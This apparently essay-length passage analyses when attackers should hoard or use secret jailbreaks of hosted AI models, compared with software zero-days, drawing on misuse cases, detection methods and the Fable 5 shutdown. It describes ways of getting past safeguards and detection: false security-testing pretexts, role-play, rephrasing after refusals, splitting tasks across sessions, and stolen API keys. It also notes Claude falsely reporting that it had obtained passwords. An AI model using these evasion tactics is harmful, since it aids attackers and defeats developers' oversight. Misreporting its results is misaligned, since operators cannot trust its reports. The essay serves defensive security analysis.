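The essay sets τ to 4.3 months, an estimate from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. With that value, the attacker should wait only if the half-life exceeds about three months.

| Half-life | Best delay | Chance the jailbreak still works | Expected value, compared with 1 for immediate use |
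|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | none | 100% | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.22 |
| 12 months | 13.0 months | 47% | 1.90 |
| 5 years | 6.9 years | 39% | 7.78 |

The last row uses roughly the median life of the exploits in RAND's study. AI developers are unlikely to leave a jailbreak unfixed for that long, but the row shows why the essay can arrive at delays of years. The calculated delay depends most on the half-life, which has not been measured.

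The gain from waiting is small when the half-life is six months. The attacker gives up a guaranteed payoff of 1 for a 60% chance of about 2 and a 40% chance of nothing, which is an expected value of about 1.2. A risk-averse attacker might reasonably refuse to wait. The exact date hardly matters, because a delay of two months already gives an expected value of 1.16.

### Whether value really grows this way

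The essay admits that the growth in value is a guess and could be wrong in either direction. Suppose the value itself doubles every τ months. The expected value of waiting is then

2^(Δ/τ − Δ/h)

The best choice is now either to use the jailbreak immediately or to wait without limit. If the half-life is shorter than the doubling time, the attacker should use it immediately. If the half-life is longer, the attacker should keep waiting, because each extra month raises the expected value. With a half-life of six months and a doubling time of 4.3 months, a five-year wait has an expected value about 15 times that of immediate use. No sensible spy agency would follow that advice, because the chance that the jailbreak still works after five years is about 1 in 1,000.

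Even with steady growth, the best delay depends on the jailbreak's value today. The essay sets that value at one unit, although its argument doesn't require this. If past progress has already made a jailbreak worth two units, the next doubling will raise its value by only half. The best delay is then h/ln 2 − 2τ, or less than two days for a half-life of six months. If today's value is five units, waiting pays only when the half-life exceeds about 15 months. An attacker who waited 4.4 months, reset the value to one and repeated the calculation would decide to wait another 4.4 months, and could keep doing so until the jailbreak failed.

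The essay also measures what a jailbroken model can do rather than its advantage over the best substitute. If open-weight models stay equally far behind hosted ones, a jailbreak may be worth no more next year than it is now. Waiting makes most sense for an attacker who expects a hosted model to gain an important ability, such as taking over a whole corporate network, well before any substitute does.

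Some evidence suggests that stronger models are better targets for jailbreaks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreaks reduced the test performance of Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 by an average of 33.1%, but that of the stronger Opus 4.6 by only 7.7%. An attacker who waits may therefore get a more capable model and lose less of its ability to the jailbreak. This supports the idea that a secret jailbreak grows in value as models improve, although test scores don't measure how quickly the profit from misuse grows.

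A jailbreak's chance of survival may not fall smoothly either, because new models arrive on particular days, often with new safeguards. Suppose a jailbreak would be worth twice as much to the attacker on the next model. Ignoring any risk before that model's release, saving the jailbreak is better than using it now only if it has a better than even chance of working on the new model. The odds may be worst for the most dangerous models, which are the most worth waiting for but are also likely to get the strongest safeguards.

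The target can also disappear without warning, for good or for a few weeks, as Fable 5 did. The US order forced Anthropic to cut off all its customers abruptly, according to the company's statement as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

### Sparing use, replacements and rivals

An attacker can use a jailbreak sparingly rather than constantly or not at all. The essay suggests that some groups may be doing this. Combining its model with Axelrod and Iliev's idea of stealth shows when limited use makes sense.

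The jailbreak with a six-month half-life is worth 1 if used now and 1.22 if saved for 4.4 months. An attacker could also use it for one job today and, if nobody notices, save it for the later date. This plan is worth 1 + 1.22S, where S now stands for the chance that the first use goes unnoticed. That is more than the value of saving the jailbreak unused if S exceeds about 18%, or 47% with a 12-month half-life.

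Urgent work also weakens the case for waiting. For the jailbreak with a six-month half-life, immediate use is as good as the best delay if today's job is worth 22% more than usual. For an intelligence agency with an operation under way, or a criminal who has to pay for servers this month, the job could easily be worth more than that.

An attacker who expects to find another jailbreak has less to lose. In Axelrod and Iliev's rule, V is what the holder would lose if the exploit stopped working. If the holder can always replace the exploit at a cost of c, it can lose at most c, and the threshold becomes w(P − S)c. In the earlier example with a stealth of 0.1, V was 0.68 and the threshold was 0.49. If a replacement costs only 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.07.

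Skilled groups may therefore have less reason to hoard jailbreaks than unskilled ones. A team like the one Davies described could treat most jailbreaks as disposable but might still save a rare method that took months to develop.

Rivals who use the same secret attack shorten its half-life for every holder. A half-life of six months means a monthly risk of about 0.12. If other holders of the same jailbreak add an equal risk by using it, the half-life falls to three months and the reason to wait almost disappears. Each holder then has a reason to act before the others expose it, as may have happened with Exchange. With jailbreaks, a rival using a different one may also shorten the half-life, since one broad fix can block several groups' secrets.

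These complications mostly favour earlier use, but the essay does identify a reason to wait that mostly doesn't apply to exploits. An exploit for an email server gives much the same access this year and next, so its holder waits for a more valuable job. A jailbreak that carries over to a new model gives access to a better tool for every job. However, waiting helps only if the jailbreak still works on the new model, and jailbreaks have a much worse record of lasting than exploits. Strategic hoarding therefore seems most likely for jailbreaks that use a weakness shared by many models, are hard to replace and have few other holders.

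### What the attacks we see can tell us

If some attackers are waiting, as the essay suggests they may be, the jailbreaks that developers catch are a poor guide to what attackers could do. Axelrod and Iliev similarly warned against judging your vulnerability to exploits by what you see when the stakes are low or moderate, because an attacker may be waiting for something more important.

Attackers can also leave their best methods unused simply because older ones still work. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* describes criminals who attack large numbers of computers. They keep earning money from old exploits as long as enough machines remain unpatched, so they add a new one only when it is worth the trouble. This produces bursts of activity separated by long quiet periods. People who misuse AI may behave the same way, since they have no reason to use a better method if a simple jailbreak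 or an open-weight model will do.

A group with several jailbreaks would also have reason to use the weakest first, so developers would learn more about those than about the stronger ones.

The size of the hidden reserve depends on how long attackers wait. Suppose a group finds one jailbreak a month and holds each for 4.4 months before using it, and jailbreaks have a half-life of six months. The group would have three or four working jailbreaks in reserve at any time, and 40% of its discoveries would stop working before it used them. Observed attacks would be a few months behind what the group could do. A much larger reserve would require more discoveries, longer half-lives or longer waits.

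All of this assumes that somebody is hoarding secret attacks. Seeing no attacks isn't evidence for or against hoarding, because we would expect to see none either way.

If people are hoarding jailbreaks, we should eventually see signs of it, because a jailbreak is worth saving only if its holder plans to use it. We would expect a burst of unfamiliar, well-developed methods soon after the release of a much more capable model or during an international crisis. If several such occasions pass without a burst, hoarding becomes less likely, though the hoarders may be very good at avoiding notice.

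Developers who catch a new jailbreak on a new model could get more specific evidence by testing it on older ones. If it also works on models from a year ago, someone might have been saving it, but they could equally have found it last week. Similarly, the forum user who claimed a jailbreak for Fable 5 the day after its release might have saved it from an earlier model or found it overnight, though it would be strange for someone hoarding jailbreaks to give one away for free.

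Hired experts have no reason to hold back their best methods, so their tests avoid much of this problem. AISI's success against every model it tried is therefore better evidence of how strong safeguards are than the number of attacks developers catch.

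## Who uses secret attacks and how they are noticed

Hired experts can show what a capable attacker could do, but we need records of real attacks to learn who uses secret ones and how defenders find out. Far more of these records exist for software than for AI, although they all leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

### Who used zero-days in 2025

In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google researchers Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record 100 in 2023. Google could attribute 42 of the 90 to a type of attacker. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reported the breakdown.

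| Attacker | Zero-days | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance vendors | 18 | Phones and browsers |
| State espionage groups | 15 | Network and security devices |
| Criminals seeking money | 9 | Business software |
| Unknown | 48 | |

For the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to surveillance vendors, which are companies that sell spying tools, than to states' own hacking groups. Part of the vendors' lead may come from Google counting flaws rather than attacks, because several of the phone exploits that researchers found in 2025 combined three or more flaws. Clement Lecigne of Google also told The Record that most of the vendors his team tracks sell mainly to governments, so governments may have been behind as many as 33 of the 42 zero-days.

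State groups favour edge devices, such as routers and firewalls, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet. Hacking one can give attackers lasting access to the whole network, and most of these devices lack the software that companies use to spot intruders on ordinary computers. Charrier and colleagues counted 14 zero-days in edge devices but think the true number is probably higher.

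Criminals are easier to notice than spies because they often have to contact their victims to get paid, while a spy who steals the same data has no reason to. In late September 2025, a group using the name CL0P emailed executives at many companies, claiming to have stolen data from their Oracle business software. Google's researchers then traced the group's use of a zero-day back to at least 9 August.

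The count includes only attacks that somebody detected and disclosed, so a fall is hard to interpret. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, a historic low. Charrier and colleagues think that browsers have become harder to attack and that attackers have become better at hiding. They attributed five zero-days to North Korea in 2024 and none in 2025, but North Korea may still be using zero-days without getting caught.

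Attackers who have a zero-day may use it only where cheaper methods fail. An exploit that Google obtained for a SonicWall remote-access device combined one zero-day with two flaws SonicWall had already patched. The attackers used the old flaws to get in and needed the zero-day only to take full control.

### Searching old records for attacks

An attack that nobody noticed at the time can still leave a trace. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) used old records to find zero-day attacks years after they began.

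They started with flaws that had become public and looked up which malware exploited each one. Symantec's antivirus software had recorded a fingerprint of every malicious file it caught, so they could list the files that belonged to each piece of malware. They searched for the same fingerprints in a separate log of programs that Symantec's customers had downloaded, whether harmful or not. The log went back to February 2008 and held 32 billion reports. If a file had reached someone's computer before the flaw it exploited became public, they had found a zero-day attack.

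The search found the 18 zero-days mentioned earlier, which were attacked for an average of 312 days before disclosure. The median was eight months, the shortest 19 days and the longest about 30 months. These durations are minimums, since some attacks may have begun before the log did.

Bilge and Dumitras found no public sign that anyone had previously known of attacks on 11 of the 18 flaws. If nobody had, those flaws probably came to light in some other way, such as a researcher finding them independently. Attackers had used them for months without exposing them, which in Axelrod and Iliev's terms means that stealth was almost as high as persistence.

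The method also missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had identified over the same period. Most of these were in files that changed from one copy to the next, so each copy had a different fingerprint. Others were in documents, which the download log did not cover, or were used against so few organisations that none of the 11 million computers in the study may have been a target.

### Whether small attacks last longer

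A small, targeted attack should stay secret longer than a large one because fewer people have a chance to notice it. If each victim has a 1% chance of discovering the exploit, an attacker has about a 90% chance of keeping it secret with ten victims, but less than a 1% chance with 500.

Most of the attacks Bilge and Dumitras found were small. Attackers used 15 of the 18 flaws against about 100 computers or fewer, and four of those against only one. But their dates and counts for each flaw do not show that small attacks lasted longer.

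| Computers attacked before disclosure | Flaws | Average time from first attack to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 8 | 232 days |
| 12 to 102 | 7 | 452 days |
| 20,000 or more | 3 | 488 days |

The listed dates give an overall average of 360 days, more than the published 312, but the rows still show fairly clearly that the smallest attacks were the shortest.

This doesn't refute the argument for keeping attacks small. An attack that lasts longer has more time to reach new computers, so duration may explain size rather than the reverse. The study also covered only attacks that reached its sample of computers and used flaws that later became public, so it would have missed the quietest ones. Another explanation, suggested by the 11 newly discovered cases, is that the number of victims makes little difference if hardly any of them can notice an attack.

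### What changes when the developer keeps the records

The developer of a hosted model can run the same kind of search with much better records. Symantec had fingerprints of files from customers who had agreed to share them, while the developer receives the full text of every request and can keep it. Once the developer learns of a jailbreak, it can look for earlier uses, find the accounts responsible and read what they asked for.

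This kind of search still has to identify the jailbreak. Bilge and Dumitras missed malware that changed its form, and a jailbreak is easier to disguise than a file because its user can reword it. Searching for the exact text would find a seller like Kriminal, which reuses one prompt, but finding a more careful user would require a classifier that detects the underlying technique.

The search also can't go back further than the records, which for Fable 5 may cover only 30 days. With records from only the 30 days before each disclosure, Bilge and Dumitras could have dated the start of just one of their 18 attacks, the one that lasted 19 days. A jailbreak used once in January may leave no record by March, unless the developer has some other reason to keep the request.

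Using a hosted model also makes a small attack harder to hide. When a spy breaks into a single ministry with an ordinary exploit, there is only one victim who might notice. Doing the same job with a hosted model may take thousands of requests, and the developer could notice any of them.

### How developers notice misuse

Live classifiers have the earliest chance to catch a jailbreak. A working jailbreak has got past them, but its inventor may have triggered them many times while testing versions that failed. Those failures can draw attention to the inventor's account before any version works.

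Later review can consider a long series of requests together. Most of the public evidence about such review comes from Anthropic. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and attributes many of the discoveries to internal detection systems and investigations. The company says little about what prompted each investigation, presumably because the details would help attackers.

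Investigators then look for other accounts belonging to the same person or group. Someone in Bangladesh who produced fake political news had rotated through 29 Claude accounts, all connected to a single custom program that requested stories in identical batches. In another case, Anthropic linked two groups of Chinese accounts through their shared infrastructure. Using many accounts therefore gives less protection if the user's habits stay the same.

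Outsiders sometimes provide the lead. Researchers at the All Eyes on Wagner project alerted Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI passed on a tip that led to a Kenyan one. These tips were about people and their activities. Outsiders have a harder time reporting a jailbreak itself. The email to xAI, for example, went unanswered.

A developer can catch a user in any of these ways before it understands the jailbreak. It can ban an account because the owner is obviously building malware, and work out later how the owner got the model to help. But the jailbreak will still work for anyone else who has it until the developer fixes its safeguards.

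### Where the trail breaks

All of this depends on the AI developer recognising harmful work, much of which looks legitimate. Anthropic describes an Iranian malware developer who used Claude through free accounts. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less effective when the user split the work into ordinary web-development tasks and spread them over several sessions.

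Stolen API keys hide who is responsible for an attack, because the requests appear to come from the key's owner. A French-speaking hacktivist who targeted European political parties in 2026 ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' own. Associates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks. Both periods are much shorter than the ten-month average for attacks in Bilge and Dumitras's study, but two examples are too few for a proper comparison.

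Resellers cause a similar problem because many customers share the same account. The developer can see the customers' requests but can't easily tell the customers apart, and closing the account doesn't identify them.

Contracts can also limit the evidence. If a developer agrees not to store a customer's requests, it cannot review them later, and only a live classifier can catch the jailbreak. A patient attacker would have good reason to look for a key stolen from such a customer.

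Attackers can also divide their work between models. A Chinese researcher who was building software to plan attacks on air defences used Claude alongside another model on a private network. Anthropic could read only the work done with Claude. If the other model had been OpenAI's, the two companies would have had to share what they had seen to understand the whole project.

When an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer has no records of its use. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. The finished system runs on a local model. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which ended the design work but did not affect the system already in use.

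### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-documented case of a state using a hosted model came to light in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company named GTG-1002 and attributed to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

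GTG-1002 had built a system that divided each attack into small technical tasks and assigned them to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to an actual attack. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained working passwords when it hadn't, so the operators had to check its results.

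The group did not need a rare jailbreak. Its operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences, and each small task they gave it looked harmless on its own. This counts as a jailbreak in the broad sense, and building the system around it took real engineering. But anyone whose pretext stopped working could invent another in an afternoon.

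The pretext worked long enough to start the campaign, but the scale of the activity then led to its detection. At its peak, the system sent thousands of requests, several every second, faster than any person could type. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and warned affected organisations where it thought this appropriate.

Those warnings show that an attacker using a hosted model can lose much more than the jailbreak. The requests contained the targets' names and details of the intrusions, so Anthropic could help victims who might otherwise have noticed nothing. That help may have come too late for some of them. Anthropic saw evidence that GTG-1002 had passed its access to the victims' systems to other teams after collecting the intelligence it wanted, and those teams could continue without Claude.

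### State-linked and military cases in 2026

The strongest public cases from 2026 also come from Anthropic. Some of the people involved worked for governments, and others did work that governments usually pay for.

| User, according to Anthropic | Use of Claude | How they got its help |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Phishing, malware and theft of email, aimed at more than 20 organisations | Not described |
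| Chinese-speaking hackers in Changsha | Search for zero-days, and attacks aimed at about 50 organisations | Not described |
| Chinese police and state security | Monitoring of dissidents | Role-play, and asking again after a refusal |
| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | Hid the purpose and split the work between sessions |

The methods that Anthropic describes were simple. In one of the Chinese police cases, Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens to be targeted. In another, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. A state security bureau wrote a manual for its staff that included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst, which suggests the bureau was not worried about losing the jailbreak.

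Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a similar example outside government, the terrorist group Boko Haram, which reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking so they can fix weapons and plan attacks. When a group teaches a method to many people, at least one of them is likely to expose it.

The Yemeni engineers met more resistance. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but Claude still helped them with flight-control software. They test-fired a rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had apparently failed. They had also built offline simulation tools, which they could still use after Anthropic banned them.

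The Changsha group came closest to turning a hosted model into a source of zero-days. The group, which included two undergraduates, set up AI agents that searched network devices for flaws around the clock. One search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group kept the working exploits in a private collection, but it had developed them in sessions that Anthropic could later examine.

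The Russian group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, to rewrite it until it escaped detection. Detection sets an attacker back much less when an AI model can replace detected malware automatically.

None of these operations used Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. All the misuse Anthropic described involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one case in which someone copied a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The stronger safeguards on Fable may have kept attackers away, or the older models may have been good enough. Someone may also have had a rare jailbreak for Fable that Anthropic didn't notice.

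Attackers wanted better models. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. The criminal tried more than a dozen routes and failed. Several attackers stole keys from AI companies by hiding malicious instructions in material that the companies' AI systems would read. This is further evidence that attackers will try to bypass safeguards as well as break them.

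Like Google's list of zero-days, these cases include only people who got caught. Simple pretexts are probably overrepresented because careless users are easier to find. The cases also come from only one developer, Anthropic, which selected them for being notable and new. It might deliberately leave out a rare jailbreak to avoid giving other attackers ideas. The cases are good evidence that well-resourced groups can do serious work without a rare jailbreak, but weak evidence that none of them has one.

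### Few valuable uses or many disposable ones

Because the developer can see every request, each use of a jailbreak risks exposing it, which matters more for a rare jailbreak than a cheap one. Suppose each request has a 1 in 2,000 chance of leading the developer to the jailbreak. A job that takes 100 requests then has a 95% chance of going unnoticed, but one that takes 5,000 has only an 8% chance. The holder of a rare jailbreak therefore has reason to save it for short jobs with valuable results, such as finding a zero-day if the model can do so in few requests. A campaign like GTG-1002's would take too many.

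An attacker whose pretext is easy to replace has no such reason for restraint. If the developer notices, the attacker can open another account and invent another story, so it makes sense to use the pretext as heavily as possible. Every well-described case above fits this pattern.

Because jailbreak use is visible, attackers have an incentive to use disposable methods when those are good enough and save rare jailbreaks for a few valuable jobs. They have less incentive to save exploits, which may survive months of use against victims who can't detect them.

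This could leave developers best prepared for the attackers who are easiest to find. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk attackers now stand out by how they coordinate the AI's work rather than by their technical skill, and it adjusted its detection systems to match. That should help it catch attackers like GTG-1002, but someone who asked a jailbroken model a hundred well-chosen questions and did the rest of the work elsewhere would look quite different.

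## From a known flaw to a working fix

A secret attack still works after defenders notice it. If the attack exploits a software flaw, the vendor has to write a patch and its customers have to install it. The developer of a hosted model doesn't have to wait for customers to install anything, but it has to train a classifier to recognise the attack without blocking too many legitimate requests.

### Three measures of the patch window

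Security researchers measure how long vendors take to fix a flaw, how long attackers take to exploit it and how long users take to install the patch.

| Measure | Starts when | Ends when | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's time to fix | The vendor receives a report | The vendor releases a patch | Median of 75 days, for 37 flaws reported in 2025 |
| Attackers' time to exploit | The vendor releases a patch | The first known attack takes place | Average of −7 days in 2025 |
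| Users' time to install | An organisation detects the flaw on its systems | It has fixed the flaw completely | Median of 43 days in 2025 |

Most of the patch window is the time the vendor takes to release a patch plus the time users take to install it. If a vendor took 75 days to release a patch and a customer took another 43 to install it, the customer's systems would stay vulnerable for 118 days after the vendor learned of the flaw. That total is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different sets of flaws. The time to exploit isn't added to the total because it measures when attacks begin, which may be before the vendor releases a patch.

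The best public record of how long vendors take to fix flaws comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. It gives vendors 90 days to release a patch, or up to 104 if they ask for a short extension, and publishes the flaw if they miss the deadline. Schoen (2022) reported that vendors took 52 days on average in 2021, down from 67 in 2019. The 37 fixed flaws that Project Zero lists for 2025 took 81 days to fix on average, and about a third took more than 90. Vendors may be slowing down, but three flaws in a single component took about 200 days each, and without them the average would be 70. Vendors probably take longer when the person reporting a flaw sets no deadline.

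A released patch may take time to reach users, because much software consists of components that other companies build into their own products, and a fix has to pass through several firms. Project Zero tries to record when each fix first reached a user's device, but it doesn't know the date for about half of the 2025 flaws. In one Samsung case, three weeks passed between the fix and the first phone known to have it. Willis (2025), who announced this tracking, noted that some fixes never arrive. Within a week of reporting a flaw to the vendor, the team now also announces publicly that it has found one, without technical details, to alert other companies that might be affected, according to The Record's *Google Project Zero to publicly announce bugs within a week*.

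### How a patch reveals the flaw

A patch protects the people who install it, but it also helps attackers find the flaw in everyone else's software. Like the buyer in Miller's example, attackers can compare the old and new versions. If the new version checks something that the old one didn't, the missing check was probably the flaw. This is much easier than searching a whole program for a flaw that may not exist.

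Open-source software can reveal a flaw even earlier, because the repaired code is public before the update reaches users. Schoen measured this gap for three browser projects between 2019 and 2021.

| Project | Average days from report to public repair | Average days from public repair to release |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 5 | 25 |
| Firefox | 17 | 21 |
| WebKit, which Apple's Safari uses | 12 | 61 |

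An attacker who watched WebKit's code could study a fix for two months before iPhone users received it. Firefox's developers keep security fixes out of the public code for a while to shorten this period, which partly explains why Firefox's first figure is the highest, though the Firefox sample is only eight flaws.

AI may be making it quicker to work backwards from a patch to an exploit. Google's researchers suspect that attackers are using AI models to analyse patches, announcements and demonstration code. Anthropic cites the same danger as a reason for blocking Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically. A jailbreak that removed this block could help even an attacker with no zero-days, who could wait for each month's patches and attack whoever was slow to install them.

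### When the time to exploit is negative

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes the best-known series on how quickly attackers exploit flaws. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives an average of 63 days for 2018, −1 for 2024 and an estimated −7 for 2025. *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026) adds averages of 44 days for 2020, 32 for 2021–22 and five for 2023.

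The count starts on the day the vendor releases a patch, so an attack ten days later scores 10 and one ten days earlier scores −10. The average is negative when the attacks before patches total more days than the attacks after them.

In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) interprets the average of −7 days as showing that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. The average alone can't show that, because old zero-days can easily pull it below zero. For example, if attackers exploit four flaws 3, 5, 10 and 14 days after their patches and a fifth 67 days before its patch, the average is still −7 days. Attackers had used one Windows flaw for 182 days before anyone disclosed it, according to research covered by IT Brief New Zealand.

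But other evidence suggests that Kutscher is broadly right. In the same research, attackers had used half of the 52 exploited flaws before disclosure. StackHawk (2026) describes another dataset in which the average turned negative even with the extreme values at both ends removed, so a few very old zero-days can't explain the whole change.

Measuring from a different starting point or to a different endpoint can give a positive number for the same events. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* measures how long serious flaws take to reach the catalogue of known exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025. CISA can list a flaw only after it becomes public, so this measure doesn't show how long attackers had been using the flaw.

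The attacks that come after a patch is released matter most to the customers who have to install it. StackHawk cites an older Google analysis of flaws that attackers exploited after a patch was available. Attackers exploited 12% of these flaws within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. A customer who installed every patch within a week would have avoided about 70% of the attacks on these flaws, but none of the attacks that came before a patch.

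### More flaws and more attacks in 2026

The newest figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reported the main findings. Monthly disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, more than the 127 in all of 2025.

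Zero-days account for some of the increase, rising from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. Subtracting them from the totals leaves about 3 N-days a month in 2025 and between 6 and 7 in 2026, so N-days have more than doubled. This fits Google's suspicion that AI is helping attackers work from patches, although Google has not shown that AI is the cause. More disclosures also give attackers more N-days to choose from.

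An AI agent built by the firm Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which companies use to manage other computers. One group of attackers exploited the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more did so within a week. The agent was working for the defenders, but disclosing what it found also helped attackers.

About half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered allow an attacker to run code on someone else's computer, compared with 26% of the rest. Google's researchers think this is mostly because research programmes tend to aim AI at important systems. The difference doesn't prove that the flaws AI finds are more dangerous than those people would find in the same code.

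Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. An average time to exploit includes only flaws that were exploited, so it leaves out nearly all of those disclosed.

### Who installs the patch

Even flaws that attackers are known to use stay open for a long time. Verizon's 2026 annual study of security breaches found that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of those in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* reported that the median time for a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon blames the growing number of flaws. Its data ended in October 2025, before the surge in flaws found with AI.

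*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion repair records that the security firm Qualys supplied for the study. Each record covers one flaw on one system, and 35% of them were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% a year earlier. About 9%, or 47 million, had no prospect of repair in the near future.

Yet the typical repair took only nine days after an organisation had detected the problem, far less than Verizon's 43, probably because the two figures measure different things. An organisation can repair most of its computers within days and then take months to find a few forgotten servers. Its fix isn't complete until it has dealt with those, and an attacker may need only one of them.

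Abbasi concludes that organisations need to automate repairs, and Qualys sells tools for managing them. Still, the numbers support the idea that people can't keep up by working a little faster. Organisations closed more of these flaws in 2025 than ever before, but the number they faced had grown almost eightfold in four years, to 527 million.

The US government responded in June 2026 by ordering federal agencies to fix the most urgent flaws within three days and letting them postpone others (CISA, 2026). At one large agency, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop. This seems sensible if attackers exploit only one flaw in several hundred and the agencies can tell which one.

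### What replaces installation on a hosted model

The developer of a hosted model avoids nearly all of this, because a new classifier protects every user at once. Cloud software has the same advantage. Google notes that cloud companies often fix flaws found by AI without giving them a public identifier.

The fix also reveals less, because attackers have neither the old classifier nor the new one to compare. They can resend requests that used to work and learn that the developer has blocked them, but by then no old version of that model is left to attack. Other companies' models may still be vulnerable.

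The developer still has to produce the fix, and the steps differ from those for a software patch. To confirm the report, the developer has to try the jailbreak several times, rather than once as with a software exploit, because a model can give different answers to the same request. The developer then has to decide whether the answers would really help an attacker. This requires an expert in hacking or biology, and experts may disagree.

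The developer then needs examples to train the classifier on, including both harmful requests that use the technique and honest requests that look similar. If every example about software flaws is harmful, the classifier may learn to block the whole subject.

The next step is to count false alarms, which matter because honest requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose 100 out of a million requests use the jailbreak, and the new classifier blocks 99 of them. If it also blocks 1% of honest requests, that is about 10,000 requests, or roughly 100 for each harmful one it blocks. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would still leave about ten honest requests blocked for each harmful one.

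Finally, the developer has to test whether small changes to the jailbreak get past the new classifier. If they do, the developer needs more examples and has to check for false alarms again.

A developer can do all of this in hours if it accepts a crude fix that blocks far too much, and then spend weeks making it more precise. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed how serious they are. That promise doesn't speed up the confirmation, which turned out to be the hardest part with Fable 5.

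### Fable 5 goes offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the US government several times that the release was coming, and that the government had not objected. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report from its own researchers, who had found a way past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

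Officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, citing a national security threat that it did not describe. At about 5:30 p.m., the government sent a letter imposing export controls, which barred foreign nationals anywhere from accessing the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

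Anthropic had no fix, but it closed its patch window about a day after Amazon's call by switching off the model, which also cut off every honest user. Software vendors don't have quite the same option. Microsoft could not have switched off every Exchange server in the world when attackers were breaking into them.

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier.

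### Three accounts of the same report

Everyone agrees that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have blocked. They disagree about whether it mattered.

Anthropic says the researchers led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. It calls this routine defensive work, just inside the safety margin. In its first statement, quoted in The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*, the company described the flaws it had reviewed as minor and already known, and complained that the government had provided only "verbal evidence" of the jailbreak. A developer can't easily confirm a jailbreak it hasn't seen, so this hindered the repair from the start.

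Sources familiar with Amazon's call gave Axios a much more alarming description, saying the researchers had reached parts of the Mythos model that threatened national security. Amazon's spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details of those discussions, so it's unclear whether Amazon would endorse that description.

Amazon's interests don't settle the question either. *Investor and Informant*, a commentary on the episode, points out that Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, supplies much of its computing power and sells competing models. Amazon could gain customers if Anthropic ran into trouble, but it had also invested more than $8 billion in Anthropic.

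The government complained mostly about Anthropic's behaviour. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

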